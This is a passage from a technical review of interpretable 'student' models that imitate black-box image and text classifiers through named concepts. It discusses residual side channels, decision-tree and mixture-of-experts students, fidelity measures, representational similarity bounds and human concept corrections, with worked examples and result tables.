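The penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between the two sets of predictions. A larger weight on this term makes the model rely less on the side channel. Debot and Marra tested the penalty on photographs of celebrities, using a model with a single linear layer over yes-or-no concepts and unnamed neurons. Accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In the unpenalised model, many of the largest weights for the class "young" were on unnamed neurons, whereas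 the penalised model's large weights were on concepts such as "gray hair". Weight sizes alone can mislead, because a neuron with a small weight can still matter a great deal if its values are large. The penalty, however, acts on the predictions themselves.

The same method failed when the linear form caused the loss of accuracy. In another task, the model had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identified both digits, so they contained all the necessary information, but a weighted sum can't pick out every pair that adds up to 9 while rejecting all the others. Models that were linear in the concepts were accurate only when they relied completely on the side channel, and the readable ones were very inaccurate. Models with a neural network on top of the concepts could be accurate without the side channel.

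Debot and Marra explain this with the exclusive-or of two known concepts, A and B. One unnamed neuron can represent "A but not B" and another "B but not A", and a linear layer then adds them. Both neurons are simple combinations of known concepts, but the reader sees only two unnamed weights, so a residual can hide a rule that someone could have written down.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits the side channel by switching it off at random during training. The researchers measured the importance of the side channel and of the concepts by shuffling each one's values among the test images and recording how much accuracy fell. On Fashion-MNIST, the concepts became more important than the side channel once it was off about 30% of the time with a complete concept set, or about 75% of the time with an incomplete one. Debot and Marra tried a similar method on the celebrity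 photographs and found that it reduced reliance on the side channel less than their penalty did.

Tapli and colleagues use no side channels because these undermine interpretability. They rely on distillation instead, which keeps every weight attached to a named concept.

### When someone corrects a concept

Suppose the encoder misses a bicycle's handlebars and a person corrects the "handlebar" score. The residual was computed from the same photograph and may still reflect the original mistake. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to solve this by modelling the concepts and the residual together. For each image, their network predicts an average value for every concept and residual variable, along with how they vary together. With one concept and one residual variable, a correction changes the residual's average as follows:

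new residual = old residual + (covariance / variance of concept) × (corrected concept − predicted concept)

If the predicted concept value is −1, the corrected value is 3, the variance is 2 and the covariance is 1, the residual rises by (1/2) × 4 = 2. If the covariance is zero, the residual doesn't change. The model then uses a sigmoid to turn each value into the probability of a random yes-or-no variable, and a linear layer predicts the class from these variables.

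Marcou and colleagues tested a version with 20 residual variables on photographs of birds and other animals, with complete and reduced concept sets.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts only | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concepts modelled together, no residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
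| Concepts and residual modelled together | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Network without concepts | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear layer on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The residual added little when the concept set was complete and about 20 points when it wasn't. The last row helps to explain where those points came from. With nine animal concepts, even perfect concept scores would give a linear layer only 76.2%, so the residual must be supplying information that the concepts lack. With 22 bird concepts, perfect scores would give 84.9%, far above the 49% that the model reached without a residual. Much of the loss on birds therefore comes from the encoder's mistakes, and the residual probably compensates for them. (The true concepts are unusually informative here because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels.)

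A large residual can make the concepts almost irrelevant. With 500 residual variables, correcting the 22 bird concepts barely changed accuracy. Marcou and colleagues prevented this by adding a loss term that penalises wrong predictions when all the concepts have their true values. Corrections then worked about as well with 500 residual variables as with 20. But they didn't test this term with an ordinary residual, so it is unclear how much the joint model contributes. They also warn that the learned covariances may be too small for a correction to move the residual much.

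The reader still can't tell what the residual variables mean. The covariances show which concepts each one tends to vary with, but those covariances differ from image to image.

### Combinations of concepts

When the concepts contain the right information but the linear form limits accuracy, the student can give weights to combinations such as "A and B". CB2 did this for pairs, but its non-negative weights ruled out many useful combinations. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of small decision trees without that restriction.

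The teacher is only the part of a concept bottleneck model that predicts the label from the concepts. The method converts each concept score into "yes" or "no" and trains the student, a set of decision trees, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. For any input, each tree tests at most three concepts and outputs a number for every class. The student then adds up each class's numbers across all the trees.

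A single tree can represent the logit 4AB. It first splits on A and outputs 0 if A is absent. If A is present, it splits on B and outputs 4 if B is present and 0 if not. A similar tree can represent exclusive-or.

Shen and colleagues tried this on bird photographs, the same photographs with different backgrounds at test time, AG News articles, and restaurant reviews with star ratings. The measure for the reviews is R², the share of variation in ratings that the model explains.

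| Task | Form of teacher | Teacher | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Linear | 79.8% | 75.9% |
| Birds, new backgrounds | Linear | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| AG News | Linear | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| AG News | Transformer | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| Restaurant reviews | Linear | 0.761 | 0.797 |
| Restaurant reviews | Transformer | 0.868 | 0.871 |

The trees were less accurate than a plain linear layer on the bird data. Leakage may explain some of the gap, because the linear layer used real-valued scores from a jointly trained encoder, while the trees used only yes-or-no values.

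On text, the trees came close to the transformers and beat the linear teachers, but this doesn't establish that the interactions helped. When the trees learned from the linear AG News teacher, they reached only 83.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the transformer teacher. The two teachers may also have used different concepts, since this kind of text model generates its own. The test set had only 250 articles, so the four-point gap between the linear teacher and the best trees is ten articles. A linear student trained on the transformer's outputs would show how much the trees themselves add, but Shen and colleagues don't report one. On restaurant reviews, the trees improved on their own linear teacher, which is better evidence that interactions helped.

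The model is harder to read because a concept no longer has one effect. In the linear student −1 + 2A + 2B, A always adds 2. In 4AB, A adds 4 when B is present and nothing when B is absent. Any average reported for A would depend on how many of the photographs contain B. If A appears in ten trees, its effect is the sum of ten amounts that each depend on other concepts.

The whole model is also longer. For birds, the student had 30 trees with 200 questions in total. Each tree has one more endpoint than it has questions, so the student has 230 endpoints, each with a number for each of 200 species. That makes 46,000 numbers, compared with 22,400 concept weights in a linear student with 112 concepts. But an individual prediction can be easier to follow, because each class score is a sum of 30 numbers, one from each tree, whereas the linear student sums as many as 112 contributions. XGBoost, a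 standard method that builds separate trees for each class, needed 6,000 trees to reach the same accuracy.

With 112 concepts, there are 6,216 possible pairs and 227,920 triples. The algorithm searches greedily for useful splits instead of trying every combination. If several concepts usually occur together, it may choose one even though another would have worked almost as well, so the teacher may use combinations that don't appear in the trees.

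### Several students

Another way to represent interactions is to divide the inputs into groups and give each group its own linear student. If the teacher computes the exclusive-or of A and B, for instance, one student can score photographs with A as 1 − B, and another can score those without A as B. Together, the two students match the teacher exactly.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, gave an early demonstration with three to six interpretable models, which they call experts. The procedure is called "route, interpret, repeat":

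1. A selector looks at an image's concept scores and decides whether the current expert should handle it. Training requires each expert to cover a minimum share of the images, such as 20%.
2. The expert learns to reproduce the black box's outputs on the images it receives. The true labels also count, but with much less weight.
3. For the remaining images, the procedure subtracts the expert's output from the black box's output and adjusts the last layers of the black box to predict the difference. This becomes the black box for the next round.

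The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of images or when the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. Each new image then goes to the first expert whose selector gives it a probability of at least 50%. If no selector does, the final residual network handles the image. With selector values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the second expert makes the prediction and the third is not used.

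Ghosh and colleagues compared this with the post-hoc models from 2022. The first four rows give accuracy and the last three give AUROC, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Black box | Post-hoc, concepts only | Post-hoc, with residual | Experts only (coverage) | Experts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 88 | 76 | 85 | 86 (90%) | 84 |
| Birds, ViT | 92 | 85 | 91 | 91 (95%) | 90 |
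| Animals, ResNet-101 | 89 | 82 | 87 | 87 (91%) | 86 |
| Animals, ViT | 99 | 94 | 98 | 97 (94%) | 94 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 95 (90%) | 92 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 85 | 71 | 79 | 84 (94%) | 82 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 91 | 81 | 87 | 87 (98%) | 86 |

The column for experts alone leaves out the images they didn't cover, which tend to be the hardest, so its higher accuracies aren't a fair comparison. Of the two models that handle every image, the simpler hybrid model, a post-hoc model with a residual, is slightly better on every dataset except ISIC. Having several experts therefore doesn't recover more accuracy than a residual does. The advantage of using experts is that at least 90% of predictions don't involve the residual network, whereas in the hybrid model the residual contributes to every prediction.

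Each expert is a small neural network with at least ten hidden units, not a linear student. Ghosh and colleagues extract logical formulas made of "and", "or" and "not" from these networks, and note that other interpretable models could replace them. A more recent system by De Santis and colleagues, Linear M-CBE, learns a fixed number of linear expressions instead, so each expert keeps ordinary concept weights.

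Even with linear experts, a reader would have several weights for the same concept and class, and so no single measure of how much the concept counts towards that class. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, only one expert uses grey legs to recognise the bay-breasted warbler, while others use a solid belly pattern or a multicoloured back. This could reflect real differences between the photographs.

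The selector is harder to interpret than the experts because it is a neural network with no formula. Its only inputs are concept scores, so it can't add information that the concepts lack, but it can take over part of the classification. If one expert always output "gull" and another always output "sparrow", the selector would make the whole decision. Six experts are too few for this to happen with 200 species, but it could happen in a task with two classes, such as benign and malignant lesions. When a neural network chooses between readable rules, Debot and Marra count that choice as part of the side channel, since the reader can't see why one rule was applied instead of another.

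The images left for the residual network were also difficult for the original black box. For birds with the ResNet-101, the figures imply that the residual network classified only about two-thirds of them correctly. The method helps find hard cases, but it offers no explanation for many of the images that a doctor or bird expert would most want to check.

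## Does the student explain the teacher or only agree with it?

A residual path or a set of trees can bring a student's outputs closer to its teacher's without necessarily making the student a better explanation of the teacher.

Suppose a teacher recognises televisions by their screens. In the training photographs, every television stands next to a bookcase, and no photograph without a television contains a bookcase. Let A be 1 if a photograph contains a screen and 0 otherwise, let B be the same for a bookcase, and let the teacher's logit be 4A. Students that compute 4A, 2A + 2B or 4B all match the teacher perfectly on these photographs, but the last two explain it wrongly because it doesn't use bookcases. On a photograph of a bookcase alone, the three students output 0, 2 and 4.

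So "the student explains the teacher" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Same answers | Agreement or divergence on new inputs of the same kind |
| Same answers on inputs unlike the training data | The same measures on other groups, other datasets or edited inputs |
| Same reasons | Experiments on the teacher itself, such as changing a concept in its activations and watching its output |

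### Same answers

ConceptDistil is one of the few concept-based students with a published fidelity figure. In 2022, Bento and colleagues used it to imitate two fraud detectors for an online retailer. They tested it on about 107,000 transactions, chosen because the retailer's existing system had been unsure about them. They measured fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the teacher's and student's scores.

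| Student | Fidelity to boosted trees | Fidelity to a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate, with no concepts | 93.31% | 98.44% |
| ConceptDistil | 91.43% | 97.10% |
| ConceptDistil, concepts trained first and then frozen | 88.07% | 94.73% |

The measure behind these high percentages is lenient. If all of a teacher's scores fell between 0 and 0.2, a student that always answered 0.1 would have a fidelity of at least 90%. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) addresses this by also checking whether a surrogate improves on a simple reference predictor. Bento and colleagues don't report what fidelity a constant answer would have had.

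ConceptDistil's agreement with its teacher is also weak evidence that its concepts explain the teacher. It outputs a weighted average of concept scores, but a neural network computes new weights for each transaction from the raw data. If two concepts score 0.9 and 0.1, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.7. By changing the weights, the network can produce any value between the lowest and highest scores, whatever the concepts mean.

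The same freedom appears in an earlier system from *Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge Distillation* (Haselhoff, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2021). The teacher is a network that detects people in photographs, and the concepts are six body parts: torso, hand, foot, leg, arm and head. For each part, the student calculates the ratio of the part's score's likelihood if the image shows a person to its likelihood if the image doesn't. The logarithm of that ratio is the part's contribution, and the student's logit is the sum of the contributions plus a constant for how common people are.

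The plain version keeps the expected distribution of each score fixed, while in the distilled version a deep encoder uses the image to adjust the distributions so that the output matches the teacher's. With distillation, the correlation between the student's confidence and the teacher's rose from 0.69 to 0.81, and the rank correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.64. Correlation is a weak measure of fidelity, because a student whose confidence was always half the teacher's would score 1 on both.

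Haselhoff and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the encoder could "neglect" the concepts to match the teacher. A second loss term discourages this by penalising distributions that differ from the fixed ones. They set its weight to 0.1, the lowest value they tried, because that gave the best match with the teacher. The encoder still changed little for most body parts, with the large adjustments being for "foot" and "leg". A linear student with one fixed weight per concept can't make such adjustments, so the same level of agreement is better evidence from a linear student.

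Even students with far more capacity than a linear model don't fully match their teachers. When Stanton and colleagues distilled an ensemble of five networks into one in 2021, their best student agreed with the ensemble about 86% of the time. Students that had learned from a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much. The main problem was that training failed to find a good match even on the training images. In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as the teacher and started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training settled on a poor match when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%.

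This explanation doesn't apply to a linear student, because its loss is convex. If a fully trained linear student has low fidelity, the cause is information error or linearity error, and either would be worth knowing about the teacher.

Later work found that the disagreements are systematic. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) found that students tend to exaggerate the teacher's confidence levels, and that on image data they fit worst where the teacher is least confident. These uncertain cases are often the ones people most want explained. Longer training didn't remove the problem. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation on small datasets, although fidelity never reached 100%.

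### Inputs unlike the training data

Fidelity is always measured over some set of inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it as the probability that two models agree under a stated distribution, so the same two models can have a different fidelity under a different distribution.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices from data on the middle 80% of areas by income, then trained a linear student to imitate the network. Fidelity is R², the share of variation in the network's predictions that the student reproduces. The table also shows typical errors against the true prices, with the student's errors calculated from the reported gaps.

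| Test data | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Someone who knew only the figure for the middle group would trust the student far too much in poor areas. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly non-linear there. Part of the drop could instead come from how R² is calculated. It measures the mismatch relative to the variation in the network's predictions, so if those predictions vary less in poor areas, R² falls even when the mismatch stays the same size.

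In the richest areas, the student's predictions stayed close to the network's, but the network was much less accurate there. High fidelity in those areas doesn't mean either model is right.

No one seems to have run this kind of test on a linear student over named concepts. Huang and colleagues could easily run it on InFiConD by comparing the students with Q2L on photographs from another dataset, or on photographs with the bookcases edited out.

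### Whose concepts are they?

Agreement on edited photographs would show that teacher and student respond to the same things in an image, but not that the teacher has a concept of "bookcase". InFiConD takes its concept scores from CLIP-S4 and CB2 takes them from CLIP, so the teacher's outputs determine only the weights. A large weight on "handlebar" for the class "bicycle" means that the teacher tends to predict "bicycle" when CLIP detects handlebars. The teacher may have no internal feature for handlebars and rely on thin metal tubes instead.

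A student has a stronger claim to explain the teacher when its concept scores are read from the teacher's own activations. Kůr and colleagues describe concept detection as testing whether a model's internal representation retains information about a concept. If a linear classifier can find stripes in the teacher's activations, the teacher at least has that information. The text version of *AnyBottle* used the teacher's activations when the teacher was a prompted Gemma-3-1B, taking its concepts from an autoencoder on them. Those concepts were also the hardest for a language model to describe, so a concept taken from the teacher can still have an unreliable name.

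A student can give a large weight to a concept that the teacher encodes but doesn't use. Suppose a teacher's last hidden layer has two activations, its logit for "tiger" is 3a₁, and a₂ responds to stripes. A probe can read stripes from a₂ perfectly, but a₂ has no effect on the logit. If tigers in the data are usually striped, a student that has a score for stripes but none for a₁ will give stripes a large weight. Changing a₂ would reveal the mistake, because the teacher's logit would stay the same.

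Testing whether concepts cause the teacher's predictions requires changing the teacher. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) defines faithfulness as the degree to which concepts cause a model's predictions. But its test removes the contributions of the most important concepts from a logit that its method has rebuilt as a sum over concepts. If the contributions are 3, 2 and 1, removing the largest lowers the sum by 3, so the test would give a large drop even if CLIP used none of the concepts.

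*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also criticises deletion tests. It proposes fitting a simple linear surrogate and measuring its error on all classes, not only the predicted one. It adds the sanity check that random concepts must score worse than real ones under any such measure. Earlier measures failed this check because their surrogates were complex enough to make up for useless concepts.

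In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) argue that training a student may overstate how well the concepts explain the teacher. A good fit shows what a model of that form can do, not what the teacher does. They instead measure each input feature's separate effect on the model, add up the effects without fitting any weights, and check how well the total predicts the model's output on new data. For a linear student, one could measure each concept's effect by changing it in the teacher's activations. If the effects added up to the teacher's logit, that would be much better evidence than a good fit that the student shares the teacher's reasons. However, Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up average effects gives the best possible additive summary when the features are independent, but not when they are related, as concepts usually are.

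### From matching outputs to matching representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, worked out when two models that give the same probabilities for every input are also similar inside. They study models that turn an input into a list of m numbers, f(x), take its dot product with a vector g(y) for each class y, and apply a softmax. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give identical probabilities, and the lists and vectors vary in all m dimensions, one model's list is an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

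Real students match their teachers only approximately, and then the choice of measure matters. The squared logit distance is

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u and u′ are the two models' logits, each shifted to average zero. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

similarity ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ)

Similarity here is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the two lists are linear transformations of each other. The number μ is the m-th largest variance among the independent directions in which the teacher's logits vary. With m = 10, μ = 2 and d² = 1, similarity is at least 0.95.

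A small Kullback–Leibler divergence gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose a teacher gives "carrot" a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion, with the other two classes in the same proportion to each other. The two models treat carrots very differently, and their logit distance is 5.6, but the divergence is only about 0.000006.

If neither model ever gives a class a probability below τ, the divergence does limit the logit distance:

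d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × divergence

But the multiplier is huge. With 100 classes, τ can't exceed 0.01, so the multiplier is at least about 8,500. It rises to over 700 million if the smallest probability is one in a million.

The experiments show how much a student can fail to learn from its teacher. The most relevant one used generated photographs of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teachers learned activations from which a linear classifier could predict both class and attribute. The students learned only from the teachers' class outputs.

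| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student matching probabilities | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute difference) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared difference) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing gives about 3%, so the students that matched probabilities retained almost none of the teacher's information about attributes, though they classified birds slightly better. On this dataset, the students trained on logits also matched the teacher more closely, with a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence than the students trained to minimise that divergence, so poor optimisation may account for some of the difference.

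A linear student over concept scores can be written in the form the theory requires. Here f(x) lists the concept scores and a constant 1, and each class vector holds that class's weights and bias. But the student usually doesn't meet the theory's other conditions.

| Assumption | Linear student over concept scores |
|---|---|
| Both models use a softmax over dot products | Met by students with a softmax, but not by InFiConD's separate sigmoids |
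| There are more classes than dimensions | Possible with 112 attributes for 200 bird species, but not with 584 scores for 20 classes |
| Both lists have the same length (for most of the results) | Only by coincidence, since the teacher's layer and the concept set have unrelated sizes |
| The lists and class vectors vary in every dimension | Impossible when there are more concepts than classes |
| No probability is below τ (only for the divergence bound) | Not guaranteed, and of little practical use |

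A more basic mismatch is that distillation shaped the student's representation in the experiments, but a linear student's representation consists of concept scores, which are usually fixed before it is trained on the teacher's outputs.

A student can match the teacher's logits perfectly without showing which concepts the teacher can distinguish. Suppose the teacher has a single activation, a, that responds equally to wheels and handlebars, so a = A + B, where A and B are the amounts of each concept in a photograph. If the teacher's logit is 2a and the student's is 2A + 2B, the two agree on every possible photograph, and the student is right about how wheels and handlebars affect the answer. But the teacher can't distinguish a wheel from a handlebar, and nobody could learn that from the student's weights.

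The result is still a practical reason to match the teacher's logits, as Ba and Caruana did in 2014, rather than its probabilities. But logits for very unlikely classes may be mostly noise, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that a student could copy it.

### CB2's attempt to align the reasons

CB2 tries to make its student reach the same answers "for the same reasons" by adding a second loss. For a given image, let s be the list of scores that CB2 computes for its groups of concepts, and z the teacher's activations in its last hidden layer. Atienza and colleagues train two small neural networks, α and β, to translate between them:

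alignment loss = ‖s − β(z)‖² + ‖z − α(s)‖²

The total loss is a weighted sum of the usual distillation loss and this term, which is low when each list can be predicted from the other. This constrains the student, but doesn't require it to share the teacher's reasons, because α and β are flexible. For example, if the teacher stored A + B and A − B while the student stored A and B, each list could be predicted perfectly from the other. The concept groups are also random, so there is no reason to expect the teacher's activations to be organised in the same way. An ordinary linear student can't use this method, because it has nothing between its fixed concept scores and its output.

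Atienza and colleagues use the alignment loss to look for concepts that a teacher relies on too much or too little. They train one student with this loss and one without it, then compare how important each concept is in the two students. They calculate a concept's importance within its group by adding its own weight to half the total weight of the pairs it belongs to. They then multiply this by the group's importance for the class to get the concept's importance for the class. For example, a concept with a weight of 0.3 and pair weights of 0.2 and 0.1 has an importance of 0.45 in its group. If the group's importance is 0.4, the concept's importance for the class is 0.18.

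If a concept becomes more important with alignment, they take this as a sign that the teacher may rely on it too much. Their wording is confusing, because they write in the results section that the teacher "might be overlooking" such concepts and "underlooking" the opposite kind. By the original definition, the VGG network relies too much on "waistband" to recognise coats, and the ViT relies too little on "sweater style" to recognise pullovers.

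Neither conclusion is well supported. Both students learn from the teacher's outputs, so comparing them shows only what changes when the student must also predict the teacher's activations, not how the teacher's reliance on a concept differs from what the task requires. A student trained on the true labels, with the same concepts, would be a more natural standard for how much a waistband should matter. Atienza and colleagues say the importances are stable between runs, but only for runs that use the same random groups.

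The students in these examples also didn't copy their teachers well. The percentage of images on which two models disagree is at least the difference in their accuracies. On clothing images, that difference was 51 points for the VGG network and its student, and 41 for the ViT and its student. Atienza and colleagues write that low accuracy didn't seem to make the explanations less relevant. "Waistband" may well be relevant to coats, but that isn't evidence about how VGG recognises them.

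### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should use a surrogate to justify decisions about bail or medical treatment. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate is wrong about the original somewhere. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time and a person can't tell when, they can't trust it.

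Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS appears not to be linear, so a linear model might give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations. People could also exploit this mismatch on purpose. *How do I fool you?* (2019) set out to build explanations that lead users to trust an untrustworthy model.

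The point about the wrong 10% is less damaging when the teacher is available, because anyone can run both models on the same photograph and ignore the student's explanation if they disagree. The COMPAS example is harder to answer, because two models agreeing on a case doesn't show that they reached the answer for the same reasons. The television and bookcase example has the same problem, but with much lower stakes.

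One response is to report where the student fails as well as how often. If a student agrees with its teacher on 95% of ordinary photographs but only 45% of night-time ones, and one photograph in ten was taken at night, its overall agreement is still 90%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that such gaps between groups matter more than average fidelity for whether a surrogate preserves the fairness of the original model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* adds that even a surrogate built to explain a single case can perform markedly worse near that case than across the wider neighbourhood used to score it. Reporting by region limits the harm from the student's wrong answers, but only an experiment on the teacher can test whether the two agree for the same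 reasons.

Rudin recommends using an interpretable model for the decision itself. If a hospital deploys the linear student instead of the teacher, the student's weights determine the prediction, so its accuracy matters rather than its fidelity to the teacher. This may call for a different student. In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, a linear student explained 92% of the variation in a network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, while a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. A student that imitates its teacher well also inherits the teacher's shortcuts. The same can happen when a student's concepts were chosen to reproduce the teacher's outputs, as in AnyBottle.

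The deployed student still needs the concept encoder, however. The word "handlebar" is a short explanation of what a deep network has detected, and Rudin's objection applies to it as well. The word will be wrong for some photographs, and the student's weights don't show which ones.

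## What does a transparent student let people do?

People can look up which concepts produced a linear student's prediction, correct a concept score that seems wrong, or delete a weight that makes no sense. The student's formula gives the exact effect of either change on its output, but only experiments can show whether any of this leads to better decisions.

### Contributions, corrections and deletions

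The student from the first worked example sorts photographs into bicycles, cars and aeroplanes. We can add a fourth concept, "road", with a weight of 1 for "car" and 0 for the other classes. One photograph shows a bicycle on a road, but a bag hides part of the handlebars, so the encoder scores "handlebar" at only 0.4.

| | Bicycle | Car | Car minus bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
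| Wheel (0.9) | 1.8 | 2.7 | +0.9 |
| Wing (0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Handlebar (0.4) | 1.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Road (0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.6 | +0.7 |

Each concept's entry for a class is its contribution, w_jk c_k, to that class's score. The student wrongly predicts "car". ("Aeroplane" scores only 0.4.) The last column fully explains the mistake. The bias, the wheels and the road favour "car" by 2.7 points, and the handlebars offset only 2.0 of that.

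If someone corrects a concept's score from c_k to c_k′, the score of class j changes by w_jk (c_k′ − c_k). Raising "handlebar" from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.9 to "bicycle" and subtracts 0.6 from "car", so "bicycle" wins 2.8 to 2.0. The formula also gives the smallest correction that changes the prediction. Each unit of "handlebar" shifts the gap between the two class scores by 5, so "handlebar" must be above 0.54 for "bicycle" to win.

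A correction affects one photograph, but deleting the weight w_jk changes the classifier, subtracting w_jk c_k from class j's score on every photograph. If a person decides that a road isn't evidence of a car and deletes that weight, "car" falls to 1.8 and "bicycle" wins by 0.1. But another photograph might show a car whose steering wheel the encoder mistakes for a handlebar, with scores of 0.6 for "wheel", 0 for "wing", 0.4 for "handlebar" and 0.8 for "road". "Car" won by 1.8 to 1.4 before the deletion, and loses by 1.0 to 1.4 after it.

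### Correcting concepts at prediction time

In an early demonstration from 2020, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting a model's concept scores for knee X-rays. They replaced predicted scores with the recorded true values, in an order they chose using separate data. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

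Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small network that predicted severity with a single linear layer, although the two versions were about equally accurate before any corrections. They couldn't explain why. Corrections helped more when the final part of the model was trained on true concept values instead of predicted ones. This is a disadvantage for a distilled student, which normally learns from the encoder's scores and may never be trained on true values.

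On bird photographs, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, such as all those describing wing colour. Even that result is optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the species-wide attribute labels revealed something about the answer.

A newer test has a similar weakness, because its corrections require already knowing the true class. Cagliyan and colleagues took images from the 20 classes that their caption-based model most often got wrong and added the top concept of the true class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points across the datasets they tested.

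Leakage affects how well corrections work, because a person who replaces a score with its true value also removes any other information the score carried. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that in models trained to leak less, accuracy rose steadily with each corrected group of concepts. Models with yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy and improved slowly, but became accurate after enough corrections. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that corrections did not improve current concept models as much as they should on images unlike the training data.

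A person with little time also needs to know which concepts to check first. For a linear model, Shen and colleagues ranked concepts by how much the absolute value of their contribution varied across classes, from most to least. On news articles and restaurant reviews, checking concepts in this order fixed fewer mistakes than choosing them at random, while following a ranking from their small decision trees fixed more than either. The test was small, with three PhD students labelling the concepts in a set of misclassified texts.

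The bicycle example suggests why the linear ranking fails. A user following the ranking would check "wheel" first, "road" second, and "handlebar", the one score that was wrong, third. The ranking uses the predicted scores, so a concept that the encoder misses completely contributes zero and comes last.

Even a large gain from corrections may not justify using the student, so *Measuring What Matters* compares the corrected student with a black box. If corrections raise a student's accuracy from 70% to 85% but the black box reaches 88% on its own, the student is still 3 points behind. For automated tasks, the paper takes the share of cases that the model handles at a required accuracy and subtracts the average share of concepts that people have to check. A model that handles 90% of cases after people check 30% of the concepts saves 60% of the work. The paper finds that a corrected concept has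 no clear practical use in five of the ten most popular concept datasets, including the birds.

### Removing a misleading concept

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave an early demonstration of editing weights. They built ten tasks in which one class always appeared with something irrelevant during training and without it at test time. In one task, for example, tables appeared with dogs during training. They then set the class's weight on the irrelevant concept to zero. In a second version, they also scaled up the class's other weights to keep the total size of its weights the same.

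| Model | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Retrained on test-like images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With residual path | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Rescaling accounted for most of the gain, but it can also undo an edit. In the bicycle example, "car" has positive weights of 3 for "wheel" and 1 for "road". Deleting "road" and rescaling to restore the total of 4 raises "wheel" to 4. The score for "car" then returns to 2.7, and the student repeats its mistake. The edits helped less in the model with a residual path, which can still carry information about dogs.

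These tasks assumed that someone already knew which concept was misleading. To test whether people could find it, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recruited 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers and gave each nine similar tasks. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per task.

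| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletion of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Participants' deletions | 71.9% |
| Best deletions, chosen using test images | 74.0% |
| Retraining on test-like images | 82.4% |

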